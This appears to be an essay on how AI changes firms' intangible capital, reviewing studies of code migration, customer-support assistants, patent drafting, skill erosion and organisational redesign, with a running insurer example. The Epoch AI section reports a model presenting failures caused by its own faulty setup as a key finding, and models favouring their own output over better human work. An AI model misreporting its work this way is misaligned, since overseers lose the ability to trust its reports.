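Counting employees also misses AI that firms buy from outside. In a longer review with the same title, Babina (2026) warns that measures of AI can lead to different conclusions because some capture capability that firms build in-house and others capture outsourcing. A firm that bought a finished claims service and hired no specialists would seem, by this count, to have invested nothing.

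### Data infrastructure

Much of a firm's data infrastructure is software, and researchers have measured AI's effect on software better than its effect on any other part of S. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes 39 code migrations, which are changes to the internals of an existing software system, carried out by three developers over twelve months. A language model generated 74% of the 595 code changes, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations.

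The model's share of the code is larger than the share of time saved because developers still have to find the places that need changing, review each change and release it. According to *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025), people review the model's code like any other code and add any missing tests. Google therefore counts a project as a success only if AI saves at least half of the total time. For some unfinished projects, Google extrapolated the saving from engineers' estimates for a set of changes. Google is also assessing its own tool, and it sells AI models.

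Coding agents have improved since then, so the saving may now be larger. But even halving the time is a modest gain in a growth simulation. It doubles productivity, which equals about three years of the 26% annual improvement that would keep rapid growth in S affordable in the earlier example.

Human review can also reduce the productivity gain from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. They used differences in when firms adopted AI coding tools to estimate the tools' effects. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but software output did not rise proportionally. With agents, reviews took longer, reviewers commented more, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. The insurer has the same problem when its agents prepare more files than its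 supervisors can read.

Chen and Stratton's data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for confidential information but did not review its scientific content.

Measured results for cleaning a company's records are much harder to find than results for code migration, which are an imperfect substitute because programmers can test whether a program still works. If two of an insurer's systems have conflicting records of whether a customer has flood cover, no test shows which is right. An AI agent could find the conflict and search for the signed policy, but if the policy is missing, a person may have to call the customer or decide how the insurer will treat the case.

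A firm can avoid much of this work if someone else already keeps its data well organized. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied a large Chinese e-commerce platform that built generative AI into the software its sellers use to run their businesses. The platform supplied the models, the data and ready-made applications. Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000), using the AI raised monthly sales by 51.6%, and the smallest sellers had the largest proportional gains. Sellers also spent less staff time on each order.

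This is strong evidence that a vendor can supply part of S, although the sales figures do not show how much human work the platform needed to build that part. Sellers on one platform also keep their records in the same format, whereas the insurer's three systems use different formats.

### Process reengineering

Trials of agents that map or redesign a company's workflows are also scarce. There is better evidence that AI can learn good working practices from some employees and pass them on to others. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how AI affects what people and organisations know. It includes a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 customer-support workers who received an AI assistant trained on text from the company's best performers.

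With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced improved by 30%, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and their quality declined a little. The assistant had apparently learned some of the best workers' practices without anyone writing them down. At the insurer, learning of this kind would shorten the slow first step of finding out how experienced handlers settle claims.

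The study covers one company and one occupation. The assistant also spread practices that already existed, whereas process reengineering means deciding which practices to drop and what should replace them. In another study that Riva and colleagues describe, Wiesenfeld and Kellogg followed a healthcare system as it adopted language models. The models helped it find, create and share knowledge, but only where it already had suitable structures, processes and skills. If that is typical, AI can add to S most easily at firms that already have some.

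### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's tasks

Redesigning a procedure is open-ended work, and Epoch AI has tested how well models do this kind of work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models attempted 11 of Epoch AI's own tasks, ranging from designing graphics to planning research. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, without human help.

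Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led that October round, each meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). For the November round, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 met about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models in that round met the full employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

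Hong and colleagues point out that a manager would have rejected or sent back the models' work on every October task, and that the models may have met the easier requirements first. A score of 65% therefore does not mean that AI can do 65% of the job. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An agent that made this kind of mistake while testing a new claims procedure could lead an insurer to redesign its work around a fault in the test.

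In the November round, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. If a firm uses AI to check AI's designs, the checker may therefore approve a poor procedure because it would have written the same one.

Epoch AI's test is small, and its rules are stricter than those of most workplaces, where a colleague would correct a draft and ask for another. The results are also changing quickly. A basic chart-making task was dropped from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step.

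### Retraining

The main question about AI and training is whether people keep what they learn when the AI is gone. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms to work with or without an AI drafting assistant and followed them for three months. Independent lawyers who did not know which group a draft came from rated the assisted drafts 0.34 standard deviations better after 10 days and 0.38 better after 90 (Nordqvist 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). Only 91 of the lawyers completed every part of the experiment.

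At the end of the experiment, all the lawyers marked up a patent draft without AI. A summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), gives the results. Senior lawyers who had used the assistant scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Junior lawyers (those with less than seven years' experience) showed no average gain, although AI had improved their assisted drafts more than the seniors'.

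The result for seniors is encouraging for the insurer, which needs experienced handlers to become good reviewers. The result for juniors is very uncertain because only 24 of them did the unaided task, including seven in the group without AI. If scores vary by about the same amount in both groups, a comparison this small has a margin of error of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. The juniors could have learned as much as the seniors, or lost ground. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, quotes Autor's warning to young professionals about "the illusion of competence". The warning may be right, but a comparison with only seven people in one group is weak evidence for it.

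Google paid for the experiment and supplied the assistant. Autor is a visiting fellow at Google, and his coauthors all work there. Google has an interest in the finding that drafts improved, but it had little to gain from the finding that juniors did not improve.

A larger trial also found that people can lose the skill an AI tool gives them once they stop using it. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues had 573 consultants from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) attempt data science tasks outside their expertise. Consultants given ChatGPT and training in using it scored higher than the others on all three tasks, though not as high as expert data scientists. Afterwards, they were no better than the others at answering technical questions without ChatGPT. Several of the researchers worked for BCG or OpenAI.

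In the growth model's terms, the consultants' firm had gained the use of AI labour, but little of the training had become part of S. That may not be a problem for a firm that always has the tool, but it matters more if the skill is judging whether the tool is wrong.

Trials with students suggest that the effect of AI on learning depends heavily on how the tool is designed. Riva and colleagues describe a trial in which 194 physics undergraduates learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. In another trial, nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 had practice grades 48% higher than students who had no AI, but exam results 17% lower. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

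A general AI model can teach physics because it was trained on a great deal of physics text. It cannot teach the insurer's handlers a new procedure until someone has decided what the procedure is, so however good the AI is as a tutor, the training would have to wait until the process reengineering is finished.

### Organisational redesign

Organisational redesign depends on who has the authority to make changes, and the evidence on it is mostly opinion. Maria Basso, who leads work on AI adoption at the World Economic Forum, told a Chinese business news service that a company's leaders have to change and that managers sometimes have vested interests in the decision. She thinks this kind of change is very hard for large firms and much easier for small start-ups (Gao, 2026, *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？* ["Why has $100 billion spent on AI failed to raise productivity?"]).

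Basso also says that many companies run disconnected AI pilots in separate departments, where the projects cannot build on each other. This spending would count as intangible investment in the model but add much less to S than the accumulation rule assumes.

Catherine Li, who heads the Chinese business of the consultancy Marsh, told Gao that a person is still responsible for deciding whether to believe an AI's analysis, even when it is clear. Li argues that firms must review all their jobs and workflows and redefine what people do and what AI does. Marsh sells advice on this, so it benefits if companies believe they need to redesign jobs. The World Economic Forum also had an interest, because it was promoting its own report on reorganising around AI.

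The insurer example shows why consent could matter. Its AI agents could draft a plan that lets them pay small claims without a supervisor's signature, and could estimate how many errors would result. The plan would take away part of the supervisors' authority. The supervisors also know which files deserve a second look, and they have little reason to explain this to the agents that would replace their signatures. Resistance to organisational redesign could therefore slow process reengineering too.

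The insurer's directors could overrule the supervisors, and could in principle let an AI system make some organisational decisions, so the need for consent may not be a permanent limit. But no study seems to have measured how long firms take to obtain consent, or whether better AI shortens that time.

### When staff lose what they know

AI could also shrink S by leaving people with less practice. Employees might still do their jobs but lose the ability to do them well, or to judge the AI's work, without help. This would be a loss of individual skill, whereas the factories that dropped management routines when they adopted AI lost knowledge held in the organisation.

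Riva and colleagues distinguish between losing a skill and never acquiring it. On losing a skill, they cite a study of doctors who used AI to find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. After the AI came into routine use, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, compared with 28.4% before, a fall of about a fifth. The study compared 795 examinations before with 648 afterwards, so other changes, such as a different mix of patients, could explain some of the fall. The study also involved an image-recognition system rather than a language model.

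For the second, Riva and colleagues cite an experiment in which 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored about 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those without. The developers took the quiz immediately after a 35-minute task, so the result is weak evidence of what people learn over a year. In the customer-support study, workers kept part of their productivity gain when the assistant went down, which suggests that some of them had learned from it.

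The idea that a whole organisation or society could lose knowledge in this way is still theoretical. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar show that accurate AI advice can, under some conditions, reduce people's effort to learn so much that it erodes the shared general knowledge they need for decisions about particular cases. Riva and colleagues stress that nobody has observed this, and that their conclusions about organisations come from studies of individuals. Some of their funding came through a consultancy contract with Ernst & Young, which advises companies on using AI.

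If erosion does occur, the insurer could be slow to notice. Its supervisors learned to judge claims by preparing them for years. Once agents prepare every file, new reviewers will lack that experience, but the problem may stay hidden until the current supervisors retire. Riva and colleagues suggest detecting it earlier by comparing how teams perform during an AI outage. Teams that had stopped practising or documenting the work should do worse.

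In the model, erosion would reduce the human part of the work that builds S. Suppose, for example, that the elasticity of substitution between people and AI in this work is 0.5 and that people's useful contribution falls by 5% a year. After ten years, the ceiling on intangible investment would drop from 1.43 times investment's starting level to about 0.86 times, too little to maintain the original stock. The effect would be small if AI could easily replace people in this work.

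### The four components compared

| Component | What AI does now | What still needs people | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data infrastructure | Writes most of the code in some large migrations and handles well-defined data analysis | Reviewing code, adding tests and settling conflicts between records | Good for code, though Google assessed its own tool; very little on data cleaning |
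| Process reengineering | Learns good practices from the best workers and passes them on | Deciding which practices to change and noticing when a test or design is faulty | Moderate for passing on practices, from one company; weak for redesign |
| Retraining | Improves work while people use it and can teach well if designed for teaching | Deciding what staff must learn and checking their skills without AI | Several randomised trials, but mostly short, and with mixed results on lasting skill |
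| Organisational redesign | Supplies analysis for decisions | Assigning authority, winning over managers and answering for errors | Weak; mainly the views of interested experts |
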